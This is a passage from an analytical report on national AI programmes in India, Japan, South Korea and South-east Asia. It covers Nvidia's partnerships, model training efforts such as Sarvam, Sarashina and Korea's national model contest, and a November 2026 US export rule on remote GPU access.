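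Nvidia assumes in its pitch that a shortage of domestic GPUs holds countries back. India's experience does not support that assumption, although Deutsche Telekom's experience in Munich does. Cheap GPUs help only teams with the data, staff and customers to train or run a large model, and India probably has few such teams so far.

### How Sarvam trained its 30B and 105B models

One team that did use the GPUs is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up and the first company selected for the Mission's support. Its earlier model, Sarvam-M, was an adaptation of Mistral Small, a French open-weight model (Artificial Analysis, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). Sarvam trained its next two models, Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B, from scratch. It presented them at the Delhi summit and later released their weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use.

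| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 30 billion | 106 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 2.4 billion | About 10 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Approximate pretraining compute | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |

Both are mixture-of-experts models. Nearly every layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only six of them in the smaller model and eight in the larger. This lets a model store a lot of information without using all its parameters on every token. The compute figures are six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. The same formula gives about 10²² FLOP for Nvidia's 2024 Hindi model and about 70 times as much for Sarvam 105B.

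In Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company describes how it trained the models:

1. It pretrained on code, web pages, mathematics, specialised texts and a large share of material in the ten most-spoken Indian languages, adding synthetic text in every category. A last phase taught the models to handle long documents.
2. It fine-tuned them on prompts chosen for difficulty and variety, with answers produced in-house, and on records of software agents at work.
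3. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Some rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether a program ran correctly, and others from written marking criteria.

Sarvam also built its own tokenizer for all 22 of India's officially listed languages. The company reports the largest savings in tokens for smaller languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

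All the training took place in India. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* mentions more than 4,096 H100s at Yotta. At a third of their top speed, 4,096 H100s could do the pretraining computation for both models in about eight days. That is about 800,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $1.2 million at the winning H100 bid, before any discount.

The whole project must have cost far more than this estimate. Failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning also use GPUs, and Nvidia says that Sarvam's earlier clusters were unreliable during month-long training runs. Still, the estimate suggests that the price of computing was not the main obstacle to a model of this class. A start-up would probably have found it harder to get thousands of well-connected GPUs in one place at the same time, which the Mission and Yotta provided.

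Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar overstated the company's independence on data when he said at the launch that everything was built from scratch "with no data dependency", as quoted in Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). According to Puri, Sarvam used a subset of Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, so the training text was partly American in origin. More importantly, the weights do not descend from any foreign model, so no foreign licence applies to them. When Sarvam tested its models in Indian languages, it used reference answers from Anthropic's Claude and had Google's Gemini act as judge.

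### What Nvidia's engineers did

Nvidia's contribution to training was mostly software. Sarvam prepared its data with NeMo Curator, then pretrained with the NeMo framework and Megatron-LM, which divide a large model among thousands of GPUs. It used NeMo-RL for reinforcement learning. Nvidia wrote that its engineers "helped Sarvam AI build" the models, while Sarvam says that it developed and carried out every stage in-house. Both can be true if Nvidia provided tools and advice and Sarvam made the decisions.

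The joint engineering work is much better documented for inference. Sarvam wanted the 30B model to power voice agents, which need to answer almost immediately. For 95% of requests, the teams required the first token to arrive within a second and each later one within 15 milliseconds. They then looked for ways to serve more users per GPU within those limits.

They began by timing every operation in a single layer of the model. The heavy arithmetic already ran well, but much time was wasted on small steps, such as choosing the experts for each token, where the GPU kept starting tiny programs and rereading the same data. Merging these steps made choosing experts about four times as fast and cut the time for a whole layer by a quarter.

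Next they changed the order of work. Reading a prompt mainly requires arithmetic, and writing an answer mainly requires moving data in and out of memory, so doing both at once keeps more of the chip busy. But a simpler arrangement worked best, with one GPU only reading prompts and another only writing answers.

| Setup | Output per GPU, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| H100, standard software | 1.00 |
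| H100, merged operations | 1.26 |
| H100, reading and writing mixed | 1.31 |
| H100, reading and writing on separate GPUs | 2.00 |
| Blackwell B200, with 4-bit numbers | About 4 |

Nvidia made these measurements itself, at 75 tokens per second per user. Its headline fourfold speed-up combines two doublings. The first came from better software on the H100, which Nvidia says is its most widely installed GPU in India. The second required a newer chip and a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight. Compression can make a model slightly worse, and Nvidia did not publish accuracy scores for the compressed version. The test assumed long prompts of about 3,600 tokens and short replies of 128. Those lengths suit a telephone agent, but the gains would be different for a user who asks for long documents.

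The first doubling halves the number of GPUs an Indian operator with H100s needs for the same traffic. It also ties the service more closely to Nvidia, because the merged operations are written for Nvidia's chips.

### BharatGen and other Indian developers

Like Sarvam, but on a smaller scale, the government-backed BharatGen project, led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, built its own model from scratch. The mixture-of-experts model has 17 billion parameters and was trained with NeMo for pretraining and NeMo-RL for post-training. Both projects launched their models at the summit, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models*. BharatGen intends its models for public services, farming, security and cultural preservation, but these uses are still mostly plans.

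In all, the government has chosen to support 20 foundation-model proposals, 12 for large models that handle more than text and eight for small language models. One result is Chariot-1, a set of models that the government launched in late November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Its developer, Chariot, was using NeMo earlier that year to build an 8-billion-parameter text-to-speech model.

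Other Indian organisations start from Nvidia's weights. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main instant-payment system, was exploring a financial model called FiMi, built by training Nemotron 3 Nano on its own data. Gnani.ai, which sells voice agents, fine-tuned a Nemotron speech model for Indian languages, and Nvidia says this cut its running costs to one-fifteenth. Adapting an existing model is sensible for a customer-service tool, since a payments company gains little from training one from scratch.

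### Who uses the Indian models

Nvidia says that Sarvam "now reaches 1.4 billion Indians", which is India's entire population. Nvidia bases this on Sarvam's contract with the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the Aadhaar identity system. UIDAI uses Sarvam's technology for spoken feedback and fraud alerts in local languages. This makes the technology available to almost everyone in India, but the 1.4 billion figure is not a count of people who have used it.

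UIDAI independently confirmed the contract in a March 2025 announcement. That was almost a year before Sarvam presented the 30B and 105B models, so the service must have begun with older ones. Sarvam says the new models run two of its own products, an assistant called Indus and a platform for conversational agents called Samvaad.

CoRover, which uses Nvidia's speech models, runs customer-service voice agents for the Indian railways' ticketing company. Puri says its platform handles about 10,000 simultaneous users and more than 5,000 ticket bookings a day. The ticketing company sells over a million tickets online on a typical day, so the voice agents account for less than 1% of them.

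Sarvam's own sales are the best evidence about demand. In November 2026 the company opened Token Factory, which sells access to models running on GPUs in India, including Sarvam's own model and Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Sarvam was already serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Kumar has said that India consumes a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. If "a few" means three and Sarvam's customers are mainly Indian, that one Chinese model on Sarvam's machines meets about 15% of the country's demand.

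Critics online accused Sarvam of abandoning its mission. The founders answered that private investors had paid for all the GPUs behind Token Factory and that the revenue would support their own models. Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, saw no misuse of public support and said the government would keep backing Sarvam as it works towards a trillion-parameter model. Government departments also use services built on open-weight models, because that keeps their data in the country.

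This defence is sound, because an Indian company that runs DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in India keeps the data and part of the profit at home. But such use does show that customers with a free choice often prefer a strong foreign model on domestic machines to a domestic model. The government may soon restrict that choice in some fields. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) says the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems.

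### Japan's subsidies and research machines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) chose to pay for part of the hardware. In April 2024 it promised five companies up to ¥72.5 billion in total for AI computing. Of this, Sakura Internet, a cloud company from Osaka, was to get ¥50.1 billion, about half the cost of its plan to install some 10,000 GPUs by the end of 2027. A month later METI promised the telecom company SoftBank up to ¥42.1 billion. The companies own the machines and use them or rent them out, and the state has influence mainly through the grant conditions.

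SoftBank used its machines largely for its own models. In July 2025 it said it had installed more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, including over 4,000 Blackwells. Sakura rents its machines to others. Nvidia said they were used by TIER IV, a start-up that develops open-source driving software, and for work on Japanese medical language models.

Japan also has larger public supercomputers than India's programme does. The largest for AI is the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST)'s ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 H200 GPUs. The Institute of Science Tokyo runs TSUBAME4.0, which has 960 H100s. Academic teams can train models on these machines without finding investors first. For developers who prefer commercial clouds, METI pays much of the bill through its GENIAC programme, an approach similar to India's.

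### Sarashina, Swallow and the Japanese Nemotron models

Some Japanese developers train models from scratch, while others adapt foreign ones. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions trained its Sarashina models from scratch. The largest dense Sarashina2 model, which uses all its parameters for every token, came out in 2024. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, mostly in Japanese and English. Training it took roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as the two Sarvam models combined. In November 2024 SB Intuitions released the weights of a mixture-of-experts version with more than 450 billion parameters, and it has used a model of about that size to develop a smaller commercial one.

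The National Institute of Informatics, a public body, was more open with LLM-jp. It trained a 172-billion-parameter model from scratch and published the training data as well as the weights, so other researchers can check what the model was trained on.

Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST build the Swallow models from foreign weights. For the first version, in late 2023, they added Japanese tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and continued its pretraining on about 100 billion tokens, mainly Japanese. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this takes about a twentieth of the compute used to train Sarashina2. The team has since repeated the process with newer Llama models and Google's Gemma 2, so it benefits each time an American developer releases a better base model. However, the Llama-based versions remain subject to Meta's licence.

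Like Swallow, Nvidia's Japanese version of Nemotron Nano 2 adapts a foreign model to Japanese, but in this case the foreign company did the adapting. In July 2026 Nvidia publicised the work of Japanese companies that build on Nemotron and said that such an ecosystem "strengthens national capability". Nemotron gives these companies a good, inexpensive starting point, but the capability to make the next base model remains with Nvidia.

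There is little evidence of public use in Japan, as in India. In one example, the Japanese government's Digital Agency chose PLaMo Translate, a translation tool from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, in late 2025 for the AI service it runs for civil servants. Preferred Networks trains its PLaMo models in Japan and designs some of its own chips, so Nvidia's programme contributed less to this success than to most others.

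### Noetra: one company, one very large machine

In July 2026 Japan moved from many medium-sized grants to a single large one, which will give a new company, Noetra, up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years for what METI calls the FRONTia Project. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that ¥387.3 billion is for the first year and that the rest depends on progress. The first-year funding is more than three times what METI promised SoftBank, Sakura and the four other companies in 2024.

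SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda lead Noetra, and 44 Japanese firms have invested in it, according to 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Its president, Hironobu Tamba, also led SB Intuitions while it developed Sarashina, so Noetra looks like a successor to SoftBank's programme, with more partners and far more public money. Tamba described the aim as a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI.

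Noetra focuses more on factories than on the Japanese language. It wants its models to handle text, images and sound, and by 2030 to predict physical events well enough to guide robots and vehicles. At the launch, Huang called Japanese manufacturers' data and know-how a national treasure. That data is a stronger argument for a national model than culture is, because foreign developers can download Japanese novels but not the records of a Honda assembly line.

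The machine, at Sakai near Osaka, will have the 27,500 Rubin GPUs that Nvidia announced, in 382 racks. IDC (2026) puts its theoretical performance at at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0. It would have only about four and a half times as many GPUs, so the rest of the gain comes from faster chips. Construction begins in April 2027, and operations are due to start in June 2028.

Noetra plans to release its first base model in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, before construction of the site begins, so it will have to train that model elsewhere, perhaps on SoftBank's existing GPUs. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips roughly every year, so the Rubin GPUs may no longer be its best when the site opens.

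Nobody has said what the site will cost, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. At Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, 140 megawatts would cost $8.4 billion. That is more than the entire subsidy, which also has to pay for developing the models, so Noetra's shareholders or lenders will probably have to provide several billion dollars.

It is also unclear how open the models will be. NVIDIA calls them "open multimodal foundation models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* says that Noetra will share the weights broadly with domestic developers, and 蕃新聞 adds that this sharing will follow Japan's rules on foreign trade and investment. If foreigners cannot download the weights, the models will be less open than Sarvam or Sarashina2, whose weights anyone can download.

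### The two programmes compared

| | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| What the state pays for | A 40% discount on GPU rent; five years of GPU time in the latest round | Part of the purchase price of private machines; public research machines; up to ¥1 trillion for Noetra |
| Who owns the machines | Private companies, including Yotta, E2E and Tata Communications | SoftBank, Sakura, public institutes; later Noetra |
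| Capacity reported as available | 38,000 GPUs of all makes from approved suppliers (February 2026) | At least 17,000 at SoftBank, AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo |
| Largest capacity still to come | 95,000 GPUs that Yotta was preparing to order | 27,500 GPUs for Noetra, due in June 2028 |
| Models trained from scratch | Sarvam 30B and 105B, BharatGen | Sarashina, LLM-jp, PLaMo |
| Models from foreign weights | Sarvam-M; FiMi, if it goes ahead | Swallow, Japanese Nemotron |
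| Known public users | Aadhaar, railway ticketing | Civil servants, for translation |

The GPU totals are not directly comparable. The Indian total covers what suppliers offered to a government scheme, including AMD and other chips. The Japanese total counts Nvidia GPUs at three organisations and leaves out Sakura and many others.

India's original method was more careful with public money than Japan's. The government paid only when a start-up or researcher rented a GPU, and a supplier that bought too many bore most of the loss. Japan's grants put public money into the machines before anyone knew how much they would be used. In exchange, Japan got a company willing to order 27,500 GPUs for a purpose that no private customer had yet agreed to pay for. India now plans to buy five years of GPU time in advance, which is closer to Japan's approach, while its own officials say the GPUs it already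 has have too few users.

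## South Korea: 260,000 GPUs and a state contest to build a national model

South Korea's government relies less on subsidies than India's or Japan's. It buys tens of thousands of GPUs itself, has domestic cloud companies run them, and lends some to teams competing to build a national model. These purchases are part of a much larger plan to bring more than 260,000 GPUs to the country. Nvidia announced the plan on 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju. The total is over seven times the number of chips that the US government licensed for either Humain or G42 a few weeks later. Four companies are due to get four-fifths of the planned GPUs, and the contest uses only about 1%.

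### Who gets the GPUs

NVIDIA (2025) divided the total among five buyers:

| Buyer | GPUs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 50,000 | Computing for research institutes, start-ups and AI companies |
| Samsung | 50,000 | Chip manufacturing, simulated factories, home robots |
| SK Group | 50,000 | Chip research and production; a cloud for manufacturers |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Self-driving, smart factories |
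| Naver Cloud | 60,000 | Business customers, robotics, models for industries such as shipbuilding |

The three manufacturing groups account for 58% of the total and Naver's cloud for another 23%. Some of the chips are not suited to training large models. SK and Naver both plan to install RTX PRO 6000s, the type Deutsche Telekom bought for graphics and simulation, but Nvidia did not say how many.

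Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea's Biggest Companies* (2025) noted that Nvidia disclosed no financial terms. Mistral borrowed about $60,000 for each GB300. At that rate, the whole order would cost about $16 billion, or less if many of the chips are RTX PROs. Hyundai's 50,000 chips would cost $3 billion, which is the entire investment Nvidia announced for Hyundai's work with the government. That work is also supposed to produce two research centres and several regional data centres, so Hyundai must be paying much less per chip or budgeting for some of them separately.

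Nvidia said the government's share would grow "over the next several years" and gave no dates for the companies' deployments. The trade publication CRN Asia put full deployment at late 2027 in *Why is Nvidia betting big on South Korea with 260,000 GPU deployments*.

The government's 50,000 GPUs are the most clearly available for a national model, though universities and start-ups share them. Naver could also train general models on its own machines, as could SK Telecom, an SK Group company that entered the contest, but the announcement doesn't require either to do so.

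### What had arrived by December 2026

Only the government has given a running count. On 9 November, the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that 10,000 GPUs bought with a 2025 supplementary budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Four days later the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave a fuller breakdown, reported in 안's *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"* (2026). The government is buying about 35,000 GPUs directly and getting another 15,000 through a planned National AI Computing Center. Of the 35,000, it had secured 21,000 and expected the other 14,000 by early 2027. The 21,000 have probably been delivered, since Bae described only the rest as still to come, but he did not say how many were running.

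Bae's figures also express computing power in B200 equivalents rather than counting chips, so one newer GPU counts as more than one. In June 2026 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the start-up Elice to supply and run about 10,000 GPUs, including Vera Rubins, with a budget of 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion), as 최 (2026) reported. In November 이데일리's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) put the year's purchases at 19,000 B200 equivalents. This is a fair way to measure computing power, but if these are the same chips, each counts almost double, and the government can reach "50,000" with far fewer GPUs than Nvidia's announcement implied.

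The first Vera Rubin machines had reached Korea by late November. Samsung SDS plans to start renting them out in March 2027, according to 김 (2026).

Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver do not seem to have published how many of their 210,000 GPUs have arrived. Delivery became an urgent question on 12 November, when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Ministry officials met Nvidia the next day, and the company confirmed its commitment to "up to" 260,000 GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia reaffirms planned GPU supply to S. Korea despite Huang's exit* (2026). But some in the industry thought parts of the arrangement had rested on Huang's verbal assurances, according to Nam's *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NPR, which removed the immediate worry. Still, a firm order would not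 depend on who runs Nvidia, so at least part of the 210,000 is better counted as announced than ordered.

### The Dokdo question

One often-cited reason for a Korean model concerns Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims as Takeshima. OpenAI's GPT-4 described their ownership as disputed, but the South Korean government holds that the islets are Korean and that no dispute exists. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) says GPT-4's answer sparked Korean efforts to develop sovereign models.

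"Sparked" is too strong, since Naver had presented HyperCLOVA, a large Korean model, in 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out. The example does show what many officials want from a national model, and why that is awkward. Japan does claim the islets, so GPT-4 described the two governments' positions accurately. A model that denied any dispute would present one government's legal position as settled fact. A ministry may want that from a chatbot that speaks on its behalf, but such a model would be a poor source for a student of the region's history.

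Changing such an answer does not require a new model either, since a developer can fine-tune an open-weight model or just add an instruction. Training one from scratch needs another justification, such as keeping the skills in the country or avoiding dependence on a foreign developer's next release. Data protection is another common motive, and Yew and colleagues mention that the Korean regulator investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad. But hosting a foreign open-weight model in Korea would also keep users' data in the country, as Sarvam does in India.

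### The contest and its GPUs

The science ministry launched the contest in June 2025. It wanted models that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI (a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft) and the start-up Upstage. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

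How hard it is to meet a 95% target depends on the test. Almost any serious entrant would meet it on an easy test, where every good model scores above 90, but meeting it on a hard one could take years. The target also rises whenever an American or Chinese company releases a better model.

The teams' main prize is computing time. The ministry originally planned to give each team about 500 GPUs at first and 1,000 or more later. For the third stage, in the second half of 2026, officials announced support "on the order of 1,000 GPUs" but did not make clear whether that was per team or in total. They put the cost at about 40 billion won per team for six months' rent, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). With 1,000 GPUs per team, that is about $6.80 per GPU-hour. If three teams shared 1,000, it would be about $20, which is implausibly high. So each team probably gets about 1,000,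 or 3,000 in total. One team's share is about a quarter of the number of GPUs Sarvam used to train its models in India, though Korea's are probably faster.

### What counts as built from scratch

The ministry wanted independently developed models but had not made clear enough how much foreign material a team could use. The five teams presented their first models at the end of December 2025, and critics challenged three of them within days.

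Upstage faced the most serious accusation. Ko Suk-hyun, head of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, said Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing between layers, and found them almost identical by cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other.

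This is weak evidence, because normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training. For two long, unrelated lists of numbers with the same mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the similarity is about:

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

If *s* is a fifth of *m*, this comes to 0.96, even though neither list was copied from the other. Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a public session, and Ko apologised.

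Critics pointed out that the code for running SK Telecom's A.X K1 model resembled DeepSeek's. SK Telecom replied that such code is separate from the model's training. The criticism of Naver was harder to answer because its model included foreign trained weights. The model's vision encoder, which converts images into numbers the language model can process, used weights almost unchanged from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver acknowledged this but said that it had chosen a proven component for compatibility and that the core language model was its own.

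The ministry ruled in January 2026 that a team could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and train them itself. LG, Upstage and SK Telecom advanced. The ministry disqualified Naver, whose score was high enough to advance, and eliminated NC AI because its score was too low.

Sarvam's two large models and France's Luciole are independent under this rule, while Nvidia's Hindi and Japanese models are not. The rule is sensible because a model that meets it, like Sarvam's, carries no foreign licence, and outsiders can check compliance at least roughly by comparing weights. But applying it to Naver was strict, since an image encoder is a small part of the system and Naver could have replaced it later. The decision removed one of the country's most experienced developers from the contest.

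The rule does not cover training data, software or chips. Nvidia said in October 2025 that the project would incorporate its NeMo software and Nemotron datasets, so a model trained partly on Nvidia's data can still qualify as Korean. Naver plans to train its next model with the architecture and datasets of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and that model would apparently qualify too, as long as Naver trains every component itself.

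### The second cut

With two teams gone instead of one, the ministry invited new entrants. Naver and NC AI declined to try again, and the ministry gave the place to Motif Technologies, a small start-up. On 18 August it eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). 정 (2026) describes Motif as a latecomer that could not overcome a high barrier.

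Motif objected. In *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), the company points out that its model had the best benchmark score of the four. It scored 47 on the index published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, against 31 to 37 for the others. Motif asked for the detailed results, the other teams agreed, and the ministry released them on 27 August. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the full breakdown:

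| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

User scores appear to have saved LG from elimination, although Ryu had told reporters that no single category decided the outcome. On benchmarks and expert marks alone, LG would have been last with 50.1 points, and Motif would have had 51.7, just behind Upstage. The user scores came from a panel of professional AI users, worth 15 points, and from 185 members of the public, worth 10. Ryu said the public's votes did not change who was eliminated, which would make the professional panel's marks especially important.

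The decision may still be right, because the government wants models that companies and ministries will use, and a model can do well on benchmarks and still be unpleasant to work with. Some people had also suspected that the benchmarks were gamed. The ministry asked the tester, Artificial Analysis, to check. It found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, so the ministry made no adjustment. According to the ministry, the teams had agreed to the weighting in advance. Motif objected but was not readmitted to the contest.

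LG came first in every category in January but had the lowest benchmark score in August. Its co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, attributed the slow progress to a deliberate move to a much larger model, which LG considers necessary to compete with the leading companies (안 and 서, 2026). SK Telecom has also scaled up, from 519 billion parameters in A.X K1 to 688 billion in A.X K2. Upstage is concentrating on getting its model used and plans to put it into the Korean web portal Daum.

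### Safety in the scoring

The published scoring for the second stage had no separate safety category. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from Artificial Analysis's index, which mainly measures ability, and 15 from tests by the National Information Society Agency, a public body. Those tests or the expert panel may have considered safety, but the ministry published no safety scores and described no minimum standard when it announced the results. Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes duties independently of the contest.

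This is a missed opportunity. The ministry had unusual leverage because it was supplying the GPUs, and it could have made a test for dangerous capabilities or harmful answers a condition of the next batch. Only 1.6 points separated first place from third, so a safety test worth even five points would have given every team a reason to work on safety.

### A second programme for frontier models

The third stage was under way in October 2026, and the ministry expected to choose two finalists in February 2027. Its doubts about the original aim, 95% of the best models' performance, were already public. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials now hope to bring the models closer to the open-weight systems used around the world, which is a lower goal. They attributed the change to the speed of recent progress, particularly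 Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The government plans to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). That is almost 40 times the cost of the GPUs for the contest's third stage. Bae told parliament that the new programme would address scientific problems and cybersecurity threats, while the existing models would be used to spread AI through industry and public services.

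Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that this division will last, because companies and public bodies would probably choose the stronger Korean model once it existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University noted that the first contest also aimed to build a frontier model, and urged the government to define what the new programme should achieve and by when. Both criticisms seem right. The two programmes make sense together only if the contest's models are much cheaper to run or the new programme reuses their data and staff. The ministry is considering incentives for finalists that join the frontier programme, but has not yet decided what support to give them.

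## South-east Asia: telecom-run AI clouds and the US licence rule of November 2026

In South-east Asia, private companies rather than ministries have bought most of the machines for Nvidia's national projects. Nvidia tends to choose a telecom company, or a group that owns one, because such firms already have data centres, power supplies and government customers. Since 19 November 2026, its sellers have needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to partners in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, but not to American cloud companies in those countries.

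### Nvidia's partners and the local models

| Country | Main partner | Plan when announced | Best-known local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Indosat, a telecom company | $200 million AI centre in Surakarta (2024) | Sahabat-AI, by Indosat and the technology company GoTo |
| Malaysia | YTL, a group in utilities, construction and telecoms | $4.3 billion of AI infrastructure, centred on Johor (2023) | ILMU, by YTL |
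| Thailand | Siam AI, a cloud start-up | No comparable figure | Typhoon, by a subsidiary of the SCB banking group |
| Vietnam | FPT, an IT and telecom group | $200 million AI factory (2024) | PhoGPT, by the research company VinAI |

These sums are planned spending, not orders. At Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, $200 million would buy about 3 megawatts. YTL's $4.3 billion would buy about 70 megawatts, half of what Noetra plans in Japan. FPT has some of the best public evidence of working machines, because its two clusters both made the top 40 of the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by measured speed, in June 2025. One of them is in Japan, so FPT's programme is partly an export business.

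VinAI and the Thai bank's subsidiary released their first models in 2023, before Nvidia announced its partnerships in Vietnam and Thailand. The subsidiary's model, Typhoon, began as an adaptation of a small Mistral model, and later versions were built on Llama and Qwen.

Sahabat-AI followed Indosat's partnership with Nvidia but needed little of the hardware. Its first versions, released in November 2024, had 8 and 9 billion parameters. The developers built them by further pretraining existing models on roughly 50 billion tokens, including Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese text. For the 9-billion-parameter model, this takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 64 H100s could do in less than two days. Indosat and GoTo have since added a 70-billion-parameter version.

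Sahabat-AI's developers started from Singapore's SEA-LION, by then itself an adaptation of Llama and Gemma. SEA-LION's base model has changed several times:

| SEA-LION version | Released | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | None; trained from scratch |
| 2 | Mid-2024 | Meta's Llama 3 |
| 3 | Late 2024 | Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| 4 | August 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 |
| 4, second variant | November 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 |

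The team trained version 1 on almost a trillion tokens, using its own tokenizer, designed for the region's languages. That was a large effort for a public project, but far short of the trillions of tokens used to train each Llama or Qwen model. When the team moved to Llama, it gave up its own weights and tokenizer.

Singapore has thus avoided depending on any single developer or country, but it still depends on somebody abroad releasing a good open-weight model every year or so. Sahabat-AI's developers also depend on the choices SEA-LION's developers make.

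### What the rule controls

BIS issued the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already obey it while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it, which is unusual for the agency that has to enforce it. ("Super Intelligence" is simply the administration's new term for AI.)

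The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two controls that matter for national AI projects. One requires sellers to have a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Sellers do not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports.

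The other control applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. It requires a licence when the seller knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides these applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social-media user sees, are exempt.

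"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak speed in trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. At a third of their top speed, 760 H100s could pretrain Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model in about five weeks. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power to train respectable models, but not frontier ones.

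An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. Buying the chips inside a foreign-made server does not help either, because the usual exemption for goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position by treating a change in who uses a chip as a transfer that can need a licence, even if the operator bought the chip years ago. The US government now claims authority over installed chips, but its main threat against operators that ignore the rule is still to withhold future shipments.

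Vietnam is not among the five countries, but FPT may gain little from that. Morrison Foerster note that the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries. Vietnam has long belonged to one of these groups, so shipments to FPT's Vietnamese site also need a licence unless Washington has since moved Vietnam out of that group.

### A local company and an American cloud in Johor

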